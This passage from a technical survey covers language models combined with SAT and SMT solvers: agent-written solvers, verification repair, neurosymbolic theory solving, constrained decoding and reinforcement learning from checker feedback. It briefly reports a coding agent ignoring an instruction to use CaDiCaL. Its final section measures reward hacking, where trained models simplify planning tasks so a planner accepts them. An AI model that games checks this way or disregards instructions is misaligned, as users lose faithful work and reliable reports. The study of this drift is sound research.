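In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, write all the code for a DPLL(T) solver. The solver handles the theory of equality and uses CaDiCaL as its SAT engine, through the IPASIR-UP interface. With 180 seconds per problem, it solved 7,468 problems from a standard collection, while Z3 solved 7,500 and cvc5 7,494.

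The first version of the solver couldn't process "and", "or" and "not", and the agent had written its own simple SAT solver despite the instruction to use CaDiCaL. To find less obvious bugs, the researchers had the agent build a random formula generator and a script that compared the new solver's answers with those of an established one. They combined this with delta-debugging, which removes parts of a failing input as long as the failure persists. Deletion filtering finds a minimal core in much the same way.

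In the accompanying post, *We Built a Competitive SMT Solver with Zero Human-Written Code*, Janota writes that the agent repaired bugs well from a minimal failing example, and that finding the example was the hard part. Such an example doesn't explain the bug, because it shortens the input without identifying the faulty code. The agent still had to find that code, but a short input left it much less to examine. In one case, it discovered that the solver could treat "true" and "false" as equal, and added a clause to prevent this.

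The case study didn't test the agent with unreduced examples, so it can't show how much the reduction helped. It reports that the agent could also locate bugs without these tools, but less efficiently. The method also depended on another reliable solver, which most new programs don't have.

The agent also found a way around a weakness of DPLL(T). In some problems, the variables form a chain with two routes from each variable to the next, and both routes make the two variables equal. A basic solver has to refute every combination of routes, 2^n for n links, because the equalities between neighbouring variables aren't among its atoms. Given a short description of the problem, the agent devised a step that works out what both routes have in common and adds it to the formula. The solver then finished these problems immediately.

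Proofs were much harder. The researchers wanted the solver to produce a Lean proof whenever it reported that a formula had no solution. Lean confirmed 285 of these proofs, about 7 percent of the attempts. In most other cases, an automatic proof tool failed or Lean timed out. None of these failures showed that the solver's answer was wrong.

### Why programs strain the template

The DPLL(T) proofs assume a theory solver that can decide every conjunction it receives. No checker can decide whether every program is correct. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, and similar limits apply to almost every question about what a program computes. A sound verifier therefore has to reject some correct programs or leave some questions open. Annotations help, but they often contain statements about all numbers or all entries of a list, and SMT solvers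 have no complete method for these.

A loop can't safely learn a clause when a verifier times out or returns "unknown", just as it can't when a motion planner times out. Neither result shows whether the model should change the program, add an annotation or allow more time. Timeouts become more common as problems grow, even in a decidable setting such as ORSMT's. With ten seconds per problem, ORSMT reached a verdict on all 1,508 problems with one to four constraints, but on only 4 of the 14 problems with at least 1,000 constraints.

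Even a clear rejection rules out little, because the same program may pass with another annotation or lemma. The possible lemmas are endless, so a loop can't try them all and conclude that no proof exists. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that worked for more than 16 minutes on a proof about cluster-management software, then declared that the available axioms were insufficient. A second run with the same prompt also failed, but a later run, prompted to find a counterexample, found the missing step and completed the proof with a small additional lemma.

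Repairs also interact, because several obligations can depend on the same line. In the VeruSteer study, Jiang and colleagues examined a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Verus reported that an invariant might fail and that the sum might become too large for its variable. The existing repair system worked on the size of the sum first and had not verified the program after five rounds, the limit. When it started with the invariant, it verified the program within that limit. The invariant links the running sum to a formula with a known bound, so it also helps to prove that the sum stays small enough.

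The number of proved obligations was a poor guide during repair. At one point, a repair that proved one more obligation than its alternative led to a dead end, while the alternative led to a complete proof. In DPLL(T), the order in which conflicts arise affects only how long the search takes, but in a repair loop with a fixed budget, the order can determine whether the loop succeeds.

Such cases seem to be rare, however. Jiang and colleagues recorded 3,224 repair attempts together with the alternative orders, and only 39 of the attempts had an alternative order that verified a program the usual order had left unverified. They then trained a small model to choose which error to repair next. On 1,270 test cases, it raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194, with 12 gained and 3 lost.

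## Designs that keep a systematic search and place the model inside it

A designer can restore the conditions behind the DPLL(T) guarantees by leaving the search to a conventional solver and giving the language model a smaller job. The model might translate the task into constraints, suggest where the solver should look, or judge statements too vague to formalize. Alternatively, the model can write its answers as before while an external program enforces the constraints. Only some of these designs keep the solver's guarantees.

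### The model writes the encoding and a solver searches

Logic-LM, which Liangming Pan and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early system of this kind. A language model translated a logic problem into a formal language, a solver derived the answer, and an interpreter turned the result back into words. Sarkar's repair experiment divided the work the same way. The solver's answer is correct for the constraints it receives, but those constraints may misstate the task.

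Later systems let the model build the translation in small steps. *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (Szeider, 2025) describes the MCP Solver, which uses a standard for linking models to outside tools to connect a language model to four kinds of solver, including the SMT solver Z3. The model adds one declaration or constraint at a time, and the system checks each addition immediately. In one example, the model wrote "vr 1xy," where a variable declaration belonged, received the error "unexpected integer" and corrected the line before continuing.

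When the encoding is complete, the model calls the solver with a time limit. A separate review agent, which uses the same language model by default, then receives only the task, the encoding and the result. It checks any solution against the requirements or, if the solver found none, looks for constraints that the task doesn't justify.

Szeider gave each of 20 problems to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, five times. All 100 results were correct on manual inspection, including those for the four problems without a solution. The problems were of small or medium complexity, and Szeider didn't test the model without a solver, so the experiment doesn't show how much the solver contributed.

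Token use ranged from about 59,000 to 826,000 per problem. A university timetable took 107,000 tokens and one call to the solver, while a version with no solution took 427,000 tokens and about four calls. One likely reason is that "unsatisfiable" can mean either an impossible task or a faulty translation, and the model has to find out which. A minimal core would narrow down the cause, but the system didn't yet return one.

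### Minimal cores for a planning theory

*Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, a 2026 conference paper by Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system that returns minimal cores. A language model receives a description of a planning domain and a list of names for its actions and facts. It writes an action theory, which states the preconditions and effects of every action. A SAT solver then tests the theory on 20 small tasks, ten that should have a plan and ten that shouldn't.

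In one example, blocks a and b are on the table, and the goal is to put a on b. The correct plan is to pick up a and stack it on b, but the model's theory contains a false precondition, and the solver finds no plan. It treats the initial state and the goal as certain and computes a core from the rest of the theory:

- picking up a block means that it is no longer on the table
- stacking a block requires that it is on the table

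The system sends the model both statements in readable form, with the failed task and a note that at least one of the statements is wrong. The model can then remove the second statement.

If the theory allows a plan for an impossible task, the formula is satisfiable and has no core. The system instead computes a minimal set of statements that explains why the solver's plan reaches the goal, and at least one of those statements must be wrong.

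To make the initial theories worse, the researchers corrupted 40, 60 or 80 percent of the preconditions and effects in the descriptions by deleting them, adding false ones or reversing their meaning. They tested GPT-5.2 on six domains at each level, for a total of 18 settings, and allowed up to ten revisions. The model produced a theory that passed all 20 tests in 15 of the 18 settings when it received explanations, and in three when it was told only which task had failed.

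In 12 of the 18 settings, the version without explanations ended with a theory that allowed no plan for any of the solvable tasks. A theory that forbids everything gets half the points because it passes all ten tests with impossible tasks. The model could reach that score by adding restrictions, but then had no indication of which one to remove.

This is better evidence for minimal cores than the graph colouring and clingo experiments, because here the description itself was wrong and the core helped the model find which of its own statements to doubt. The comparison has gaps, though. For impossible tasks, the longer message also included the faulty plan, and the researchers didn't test fresh attempts.

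All three failures were in Mystery, a renamed version of Blocks World, where the best theories passed between 12 and 16 tests. Vasileiou and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't use its knowledge of blocks to interpret the explanations. Their method also requires someone to prepare the 20 tasks, who must know what the correct theory should allow. Passing these tasks doesn't prove the theory correct for others, and each test considers only plans up to a fixed length.

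### The model guides a complete solver

If the task is already formal, a model can help the solver without translating anything. For instance, it can pick the solver's next decision, because the answer is correct whichever decision it picks.

SAT researchers used machine learning for this well before large language models. In 2016, Liang, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Learning Rate Based Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers*, proposed to branch on the variables that contribute to the most learned clauses. If the engine learns five clauses while a variable has a value, and the variable contributes to two of them, its learning rate for that period is r = 2/5. The solver keeps a running average Q for each variable and updates it with the formula

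Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr,

where α controls the weight of recent results. With α = 0.4, a variable with Q = 0.2 moves to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28. The engine branches on the unassigned variable with the highest Q. With two refinements, this heuristic, called LRB, solved 1,279 problems from past SAT competitions. The same solver with VSIDS, the dominant heuristic of the time, solved 1,179.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning*, trained a transformer to choose the solver's next decision. They trained it on finished solver runs from which they had removed the decisions that the solver later undid. Replaying such a run on the same problem needed only about 4 percent of the original propagations. Nearly perfect guidance could therefore avoid most of the propagation, but the cleaned-up run is available only after the problem has been solved. During a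 search, the solver queries the transformer a limited number of times and uses its ordinary heuristic when the transformer's prediction is uncertain. This reduced propagation on random problems with up to 100 variables.

A large language model takes seconds to respond, which is far too slow for a choice that a solver makes thousands of times. Each response therefore has to be more useful to the solver. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (Lv, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to formulas that make claims about every entry of an array. No procedure can decide all such formulas, and solvers often fail because they don't find the one entry that matters.

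For example, suppose a formula stores a negative number x at a valid position t in an array and then requires every entry to be at least zero. The contradiction appears as soon as the solver applies the requirement to position t. In real problems, auxiliary definitions may hide t, so the solver tries many other positions first.

The system, LINGUAARRAY, runs up to ten rounds of the following steps.

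1. The language model suggests terms, such as t, to which the solver should apply the "for every" statements.
2. The system replaces each such statement with its instances for these terms. The new formula is weaker than the original, so if the solver finds it unsatisfiable, the original is unsatisfiable too.
3. Otherwise, the model suggests extra constraints, such as "i and j differ", and the system adds them to the original formula. The new formula is stronger, so any solution to it also solves the original.
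4. If the stronger formula has no solution, the suggestions may be to blame. The solver therefore tests whether each one follows from the original formula, by combining the original with the suggestion's negation. If all these combinations are unsatisfiable, so is the original. If one has a solution, that solution also solves the original.

The system discards malformed suggestions. If no round produces a certified answer, it gives the original formula to the ordinary solver for the remaining time. The language model therefore can't cause a wrong answer. It can cause the system to miss an answer by using up time, but the ordinary solvers took only a few seconds on most of the problems they could solve.

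The researchers tested 1,015 problems with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, including the model's response time. The table gives the number solved.

| Source of the suggestions | With Z3 | With cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary solver alone | 141 | 321 |
| the same steps with no suggestions | 143 | 322 |
| random but well-formed suggestions | 436 | 445 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 701 | 659 |

Random suggestions account for more than half of the gain with Z3 and over a third of the gain with cvc5. They helped mainly on satisfiable problems. On unsatisfiable problems, they raised the number solved with Z3 only from 28 to 50, while DeepSeek's suggestions raised it to 164. A problem may remain satisfiable under many different extra constraints, but a proof of contradiction needs the right terms, and the language model seems to help most by choosing them.

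About 13 percent of the terms DeepSeek suggested were invalid, compared with less than 2 percent of the constraints. In later rounds, roughly 60 percent of the constraints and 65 percent of the terms repeated earlier ones. This repetition wastes some rounds before the ordinary solver takes over, but a repeated suggestion can still help when combined with a new one.

The reasoning version of DeepSeek often took nearly 600 seconds per query, which left time for at most two rounds, and it solved fewer problems. Results also vary between runs. With a newer DeepSeek model and Z3, three runs solved 685, 692 and 692 problems, but all three solved only 602 of the same problems. The solver certifies every answer, so this variation affects only which problems the system solves.

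### The model as theory solver

Some rules can't be fully formalized. A content policy might forbid messages that address a group, target it by a trait such as religion, and contain bias, violence or a call for genocide. These conditions combine logically, but deciding whether a message "contains bias" takes judgement. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes Logitext, a system in which Z3 handles the logic and a language model acts as the theory solver for conditions that require judgement.

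If C1 to C5 stand for the five conditions, a message breaks the policy when C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (C3 ∨ C4 ∨ C5) is true, where ∧ means "and". A moderator can use Logitext to generate test messages for every variant of the rule. Z3 picks a combination of truth values that satisfies the formula, and the language model writes a message to match. The model then judges each condition separately. If any judgement differs from the required value, the model revises the message, up to a fixed number of rounds. If no message passes, Z3 blocks that combination and picks another. When no combinations remain, Logitext reports that no such message exists.

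Dividing the work between Z3 and the language model helps most with the logic. When asked to list all the combinations that satisfy a policy, GPT-5 missed more than 99 percent of those Z3 could find. With Logitext, even the small GPT-5 nano wrote suitable messages almost every time, while GPT-5 alone did noticeably worse on complex policies. A language model also judged these messages inside the loop, so the success rate partly reflects agreement with that judge.

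Logitext had mixed results classifying existing texts with known labels. In an extended test, it beat ordinary prompting with examples on seven of ten legal and general tasks. On one legal task about disclosing certification, it scored 33 percent, while ordinary prompting scored 72 percent. Oh and colleagues attribute most of Logitext's failures to misjudging single conditions, in cases where a model that read the whole text at once could still reach the right label.

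These errors tend to repeat. The researchers ran one policy 100 times per message with GPT-4.1 nano and found that most judgements were either always right or always wrong. Asking again and taking a majority vote would therefore correct few errors. Some errors don't affect the policy's result, because a wrong judgement of one condition makes no difference if another condition joined to it by "or" is true.

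### What a false rejection does to learned clauses

DPLL(T) relies on the theory solver to be right both when it accepts an assignment and when it rejects one. If the theory solver accepts an inconsistent assignment, DPLL(T) returns one wrong answer, which someone can inspect. A false rejection is harder to notice because it becomes a learned clause.

In the workshop problem, p and q are requirements, and a schedule exists in which the customer accepts a late delivery. Suppose a faulty theory solver reported that p and q contradict each other. The engine would learn ¬p ∨ ¬q, which conflicts with the two requirements. With no decision left to undo, it would report that no schedule exists. A program that checked only the engine's Boolean reasoning would accept this result, because every step follows from the false clause.

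Liang and colleagues note that a learned clause can block exponentially many similar conflicts. A false clause can therefore block exponentially many valid solutions. The engine also combines it with other clauses to derive new ones, which can still block valid solutions after the false clause is deleted.

Logitext blocks only the complete combination that failed. This would be a weakness with a reliable theory solver, but it is safer with an unreliable one because each mistake removes only one combination. Removing one combination can still lead to a wrong answer. If the moderator wants a forbidden message without violence or genocide, only one combination of the five conditions remains, with C1, C2 and C3 true. If the model fails to write or recognise such a message, Logitext reports that none exists.

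The prompts that Oh and colleagues reproduce contain an example of such a mistake. The model had to write a text that refers to a government building but names no party, politician or royal family. It wrote about a video game with a dome like the Capitol's. The judge marked "names of political figures" as true and gave the reason that no such names appeared in the text. It made the same kind of error on three other conditions. The judge may have confused "this statement is true" with "the text meets the requirement".

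Such errors add up in long policies. If each judgement were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a message that met all 22 conditions would pass only 0.95^22, or about 32 percent, of the time. Further rounds would help if the errors were random, but would help less if the model kept making the same error.

Failing to find a suitable text would not prove that none exists, even if every judgement were correct. The system could treat blocked combinations as temporary and retry them with more rounds, as in robot planning. It could also report "not found" instead of "unsatisfiable".

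### A store of commitments outside the model

A program can also keep the record that a language model keeps unreliably in its prompt. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) studies models that answer several questions about the same set of facts. For each question, the model decides whether a statement follows from the facts, contradicts them or remains unknown. Answers that look plausible individually may be inconsistent as a set.

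Each time the model answers, the system translates the answer into a formal commitment and adds it to a store that also contains the facts. A SAT or SMT solver checks whether everything in the store can be true at once. If not, the solver returns a core of conflicting commitments, and the model may revise its latest answer or withdraw earlier ones. After two failed repairs, the system drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

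In one example about meetings in a room of limited size, the model first answers that meetings A and B can overlap, and later that the room's capacity is never exceeded. These answers conflict under the stated facts. The system finds the conflict and changes the first answer to "unknown".

The table shows averages for five models.

| Method | Answers correct (%) | Question sets without contradiction (%) | Time compared with no solver |
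|---|---|---|---|
| no solver | 77 | 52 | 1.00 |
| check, with "unknown" after a conflict | 78 | 84 | 1.29 |
| check and retry, without the core | 79 | 88 | 1.42 |
| check and retry, with the core | 81 | 91 | 1.51 |

Most of the gain in consistency came from the check itself, and the core added three percentage points. A model can also avoid contradictions by answering "unknown" more often. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, but this is hard to reconcile with their method. For DeepSeek-R1, the check alone made another 30 percent of the question sets consistent. With about five questions per set, changing even one answer in each of these sets to "unknown" should have raised the share by about six points, but they report a rise of only one point.

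Consistency doesn't guarantee truth either. If the facts neither prove nor refute a statement, the model can wrongly answer that it follows, and the store remains satisfiable. The solver could often catch this error by testing whether the translated statement follows from the formal facts. The store is more useful when some of the model's commitments come from judgement or outside knowledge that those facts don't contain.

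Unlike a learned clause, a commitment isn't a logical consequence of the problem, so the system must be able to withdraw it. The repair rule gives priority to earlier commitments, so an early mistake can force a later correct answer to change. The translation can also be wrong. In a manual check, about 93 percent of extracted commitments matched the model's answers.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents violations while the model is writing, whereas the store detects them after the model has written its answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Before the model picks one, a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. This can hold the model to a required format or a list of allowed actions without relying on the model's recall of the rule.

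In the workshop, suppose the model has written that A starts at hour 0 and B at hour 3, and must give a time for C. Under q, C can't start before hour 7. If the model gives hour 5 a probability of 0.6, hour 7 a probability of 0.3 and hour 8 a probability of 0.1, the program removes hour 5, and the probabilities of hours 7 and 8 rise to 0.75 and 0.25. A learned clause can work in the same way, as long as the program can recognise the clause's literals in the text. Neo, the program synthesizer with the statistical model, enforced its explanations this way, but on functions instead of tokens.

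The hard part is rejecting a choice before it leads to a dead end. If no task may start after hour 9, a program that checks only whether a rule has already been violated will allow B at hour 6. C would then have to start at hour 10 or later, so no permitted token remains. A program with theory propagation would derive in advance that B can't start after hour 5. In general, deciding whether unfinished text can still become a valid answer is as hard as solving the rest of the problem. The alternative is to let the program backtrack, which turns decoding into a systematic search. Szeider mentions GenCP as one system that moves in this direction. In GenCP, a language model helps generate the possible values for a constraint solver that writes text.

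Removing tokens one at a time also changes how often the model produces each valid answer. Suppose it chooses hour 5 for B with probability 0.9 and hour 3 with probability 0.1. Without constraints, it would then write a valid time for C in 1 percent of cases after hour 5 and 50 percent after hour 3. About 15 percent of its valid schedules would therefore have B at hour 5, since 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.05) is about 0.15. With constrained decoding, 90 percent do, so most of the valid schedules it produces are ones it would rarely have written otherwise. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so users of a hosted model depend on what the provider supports.

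### How the designs compare

| Design | Are accepted answers correct? | Can it miss a solution? | Does it stop? | What must be formal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model writes the encoding | yes, for the encoding | only if the encoding is wrong or the solver gives up | yes, with limits on time and revisions | the whole task |
| model guides the solver | yes | no more than the ordinary solver, apart from lost time | as the ordinary solver does | the whole task |
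| model as theory solver | only if its judgements are right | yes, after a false rejection | yes, since the combinations are finite | the logical connections |
| store of commitments | they are consistent, but may be false | yes, a correct answer may become "unknown" | yes, with a limit on repairs | the facts and each answer |
| constrained decoding | yes, for the rules that the program enforces | yes, unless it can backtrack | yes, with a limit on length | the enforced rules, in a form that works on unfinished text |

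Guidance is the only design in which the model's mistakes waste time but do no other harm, and it requires a task that someone has already formalized correctly. Logitext needs the least formalization and gives the weakest guarantees. Many tasks fall between these cases. In planning a trip, for instance, a solver can handle dates and prices exactly but can't judge whether a hotel is "quiet", so a designer could use the model only for that judgment. An error about one hotel could then exclude a good plan or admit a noisy room, but it couldn't produce a plan that exceeds the budget.

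## Training a model on the checker's explanations

A learned clause is exact and binding, but it is useless for a different problem because its literals refer to choices in the original one. Training a generator adjusts its weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on, and an adjustment after one failure can make similar mistakes less likely on other problems too. However, the model can still repeat the mistake, and the adjustment may also discourage correct outputs.

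Most methods of this kind use reinforcement learning, with the checker supplying the reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. An explanation can change the reward, or it can be part of the model's input while the reward still depends only on the verdict.

### Conflicts as training data for a synthesizer

Neo, the program synthesizer by Feng and colleagues, stores conflicts as learned clauses and leaves its statistical model unchanged. Concord, the synthesizer in *Program Synthesis Using Deduction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020), uses the same kind of conflict to retrain its model during the search. It builds a program one choice at a time, and the model, a small neural network called the policy, gives each choice a probability. Concord's checker, called the deduction engine, works like Neo's and uses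 the core of one rejected program to derive others that would fail for the same reason.

In one example, Concord has to turn the list 65, 2, 73, 62, 78 into 143, 129, 213, 204, 345. Its partial program adds the reversed list to a second list, and it chooses *take*, which keeps only the first few entries, to produce that second list. The engine rejects the program because the two lists must have the same length. The function *drop*, which removes the first few entries, would fail for the same reason, so the update lowers the probability of both functions, even though Concord never tried *drop*.

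| Function for the second list | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| *take* | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| *drop* | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| running total | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The running total is the right choice because adding 65, 67, 140, 202, and 280 to the reversed list gives the required output. A learned clause would have excluded the first two functions.

The usual training formula applies only to examples from the policy's own attempts, so Concord corrects for the programs that the engine derives with an importance weight. If the engine returns k programs and Concord draws one at random, the weight is k times the probability that the policy would have written that program. For k = 2, a program with probability 0.09 gets a weight of 0.18, and one with probability 0.001 gets 0.002. A mistake that the policy would almost never make therefore has almost no effect on training.

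Chen and colleagues tested four versions of Concord on 100 list-processing tasks, with five minutes per task.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| complete system | 82 |
| updates only from the program that Concord tried | 65 |
| no deduction engine, reward for the share of examples passed | 65 |
| deduction engine, but no updates | 56 |

The first two versions differ only in whether the update includes the other programs that the explanation rules out, so the gap of 17 tasks is good evidence that an explanation can be a better training signal than a verdict. With its exact memory, Neo solved 71 of the same tasks, more than any reduced version of Concord but fewer than the complete one, which also had the advantage of running three copies of its network.

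Concord starts every new task with the original policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether learning on one task helps with the next. The policy is also tiny by current standards, with a single hidden layer of 256 units.

### A reward for each token

*RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024), short for reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback, applied a similar idea to language models. It was partly inspired by LRB, a branching heuristic that favours variables involved in many learned clauses. Each training step has four parts.

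1. The model writes an output in a formal language, such as a C++ program.
2. A tool checks the output and returns a certificate, a compact record of what is wrong, such as a compiler's list of errors.
3. A reward function converts the certificate into a vector with one number for each token of the output.
4. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes tokens with better-than-expected rewards more likely. It limits the size of each update so that one batch of outputs can't change the model too much.

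For C++, every token in a line the compiler flags gets 0. Tokens in the other lines get 1 + r, where r is the share of tests the program passes, and r is 0 if the program doesn't compile. Suppose the model has to add up the numbers from 1 to n and writes the four lines below as the body of its program. The compiler flags the third line because the variable `j` doesn't exist. In a later attempt, the model writes `i` instead, and the program passes three of four tests.

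| Line | Reward per token, first attempt | Reward per token, later attempt |
|---|---|---|
| `int n, s = 0;` | 1 | 1.75 |
| `cin >> n;` | 1 | 1.75 |
| `for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) s += j;` | 0 | 1.75 |
| `cout << s;` | 1 | 1.75 |

A scalar reward for compiling would have given 0 to every token in the first attempt, including those in the three good lines. RLSF gives 0 only to the tokens in the line with the error. The compiler also reports that `j` is undeclared, but RLSF doesn't use this information, so the correct beginning of the loop on that line gets 0 along with the mistake.

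The flagged line isn't always the faulty one, either. If the model had forgotten to declare `s`, the compiler would have flagged a later line that uses it. Once a program compiles, the reward no longer singles out any line. The later attempt might fail its fourth test because the sum is too large for an `int`, but the line that declares `s` as an `int` gets the same reward as the others.

### Does the token-level reward make the difference?

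Jha and colleagues first trained each model on correct examples, then continued training with either a scalar reward or RLSF. The table shows the percentage of C++ programs that compiled, followed by the percentage that passed all tests.

| Model | Examples only | Scalar reward | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 2B | 11.3 / 9.0 | 54.9 / 12.8 | 64.0 / 28.8 |
| Stable Code 3B | 12.0 / 10.0 | 48.4 / 9.2 | 54.3 / 16.1 |
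| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 2.2 / 1.6 | 20.0 / 3.9 | 38.9 / 14.5 |

The code experiment can't isolate the effect of the token-level reward. The scalar reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while RLSF's reward also depended on the test results. That difference alone could explain why more programs passed all tests with RLSF. A fairer baseline would have given the whole program a single reward of 1 + r. The higher share of programs that compiled is better evidence, because both rewards encouraged compiling, though RLSF's reward for it was up to twice as large. GPT-3.5 passed all tests in 21 percent of cases, but it had no training on this task.

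In the chemistry tasks, the models wrote molecules as strings of characters to match a description, predict the product of a reaction, or find the starting materials for a product. A chemistry program identified the character responsible for an error such as an unclosed ring. When the task was to predict a product, RLSF also penalised atoms that didn't occur in the starting materials. RLSF penalised the whole output for errors that have no location, such as a missing required group of atoms.

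The scalar baseline used the same criteria here, so the comparison is more closely matched. Across two models and three tasks, RLSF raised the share of exactly correct molecules by 3.6 to 10.9 percentage points over the scalar reward. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B on predicting products, where the share was 10.4 percent with the scalar reward and 21.3 percent with RLSF.

The clearest ablation uses the 24 game. A computer algebra system checked the models' arithmetic, and the researchers trained each model with either a scalar reward or RLSF's token-level feedback. They tested the models with Tree of Thoughts, a search procedure that has the model propose several next steps and explores the promising ones. Llama 2 7B won 1 of 100 games before this training, 1 after training with the scalar reward and 26 after RLSF. For Gemma 2B, the numbers were 2, 1 and 17. The scalar reward may have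 failed to help because a weak model makes some mistake in nearly every response, so nearly all of them get the same score. GPT-4, a much larger model, still did better than both, winning 69 games with the same search and no extra training.

### Training on the text of the message

RLSF needs a hand-written rule to turn each certificate into numbers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model itself to identify from the message which tokens were at fault. The paper compares this method, SDPO, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so every token in a passing program scores 0.75 and every token in a failing one scores −0.25. If all eight fail, every token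 scores 0 and the model learns nothing, however informative the error messages are.

SDPO adds the checker's message to the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its original answer. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the message to its probability without it. In the paper's example, a model has to list the numbers up to n and writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." If the message lowers the probability of `+ 1` from 0.8 to 0.1, that token scores ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. Training then makes the token less likely even when the message is absent.

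On competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO. Only SDPO used the error messages, but it also scores individual tokens and shows the model a correct answer from the same group whenever there is one. On science questions and tool use, where the checker returned no text, SDPO still scored higher, with 70.2 percent to GRPO's 66.6 percent. The messages may therefore account for only part of the gain on programming problems.

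Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to train a model on a single hard problem while the model was trying to solve it. They chose problems that the original model had less than a 3 percent chance of solving in 64 attempts. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either fresh sampling or a conversation with feedback to reach the same chance of success. This suggests that storing feedback in the weights can work better than keeping it in the prompt, even within one problem, though the comparison counts only attempts, not the computation needed to update the weights.

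The method depends on how well the model already understands the message. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out this limitation in earlier self-distillation. SDPO's gains also grew with model size. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) proposes training a second model to write feedback that improves the first model's results, and notes that long, unconstrained feedback can make a model worse. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that models trained on critiques may also learn to follow false ones.

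### Explanations in the prompt, verdicts in the reward

Several recent systems let the model read the solver's messages but base the reward on verdicts. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning tasks into PDDL for the planner Fast Downward. The model plays three roles. The Actor writes the translation, and the Judge predicts whether the planner will find a plan. If the planner fails, the Editor reads diagnostics such as "unreachable goal" and revises the translation up to five times.

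The Actor receives 1 if the first translation is solvable, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. The Editor receives 1 for eventual success minus 0.1 per revision, so success after two revisions gives a reward of 0.8. Neither reward includes a term for the diagnostics, but the Editor can still learn to use them if doing so leads to success more often.

The trained model produced solvable translations for 70.8 percent of tasks, averaged over four planning domains, with at most six planner calls per task. The same model without this training reached 49.8 percent with the same diagnostics. Training clearly helped, but the researchers didn't train an Editor without diagnostics, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

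Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained models to write programs for solvers and read the output before answering. After preliminary training on worked examples, the model practised on puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold. It could earn four rewards:

- 0.1 for an answer in the required format
- 0.1 for a working call to the specified solver
- 1 for the correct answer
- 1 for an encoding that Z3 proves equivalent to the puzzle's true formula

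A wrong answer lowers the reward by slightly more than 1 and "I don't know" leaves it unchanged, so guessing between yes and no lowers the reward on average. If the encoding is wrong, Z3 can find a case where the two formulas differ, but the reward depends only on the verdict.

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 14.1 to 97.2 percent, though the starting score was low mostly because answers were in the wrong format. On a separate collection that included Sudoku and mazes, the model improved from 33.9 to 59.9 percent. A simpler training method that did not use these solvers or check the encoding reached 47.9 percent on that collection.

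Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, call their method "solver-guided feedback", but Z3 contributes only a yes-or-no answer to the reward, based on whether the model's constraint is equivalent to the correct one.

Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, likewise record the solver's logs but reward the model only for using the right format and matching the known answer. Their model averaged 60.5 percent on five benchmarks, slightly above the 59.4 percent of a model trained on worked solutions. The untrained model scored 42.3 percent in the main comparison, but it averaged 56.6 percent in a separate test where it reasoned before writing code, so training may have added only about four points.

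Some of what the model learned from rewards based on answers carried over to other software. When the researchers replaced the solver Gurobi with OR-Tools without further training, this model still averaged 52.6 percent, while the model trained on worked solutions for Gurobi fell to 3.2 percent.

Human reviewers examined 516 problems to see which errors had disappeared. Mistakes in the variables, such as allowing half a vehicle, fell from 6.6 to 0.8 percent of the problems. Wrong constraints fell only from 18.0 to 16.1 percent, and wrong objectives from 13.0 to 12.6 percent. An explanation that identified the wrong constraint might help more, but the study didn't test this.

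Evidence from program verification is also limited. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model over several rounds of feedback from the Dafny verifier. The average reward on new problems rose to about 0.32. The study changed the model, software, form of interaction and reward at once, and the paper cautions against treating the result as an isolated test.

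### Rewards for solving the wrong problem

A planner tests the translation without access to the original text. If the task is to stack three blocks, a translation that specifies only two is easier to solve and earns the same reward. Training can therefore teach a model to simplify the problem.

Zhang and colleagues measured drift, the share of solvable translations that misrepresent the task. They used a reference checker, kept out of training, to compare the goals, objects and actions in each solvable translation with those in the original task.

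| Method | Solvable (%) | Solvable and faithful (%) | Drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model, up to six attempts | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| training on the planner's verdict alone | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| multi-role training without the Judge | 44.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| complete multi-role training | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

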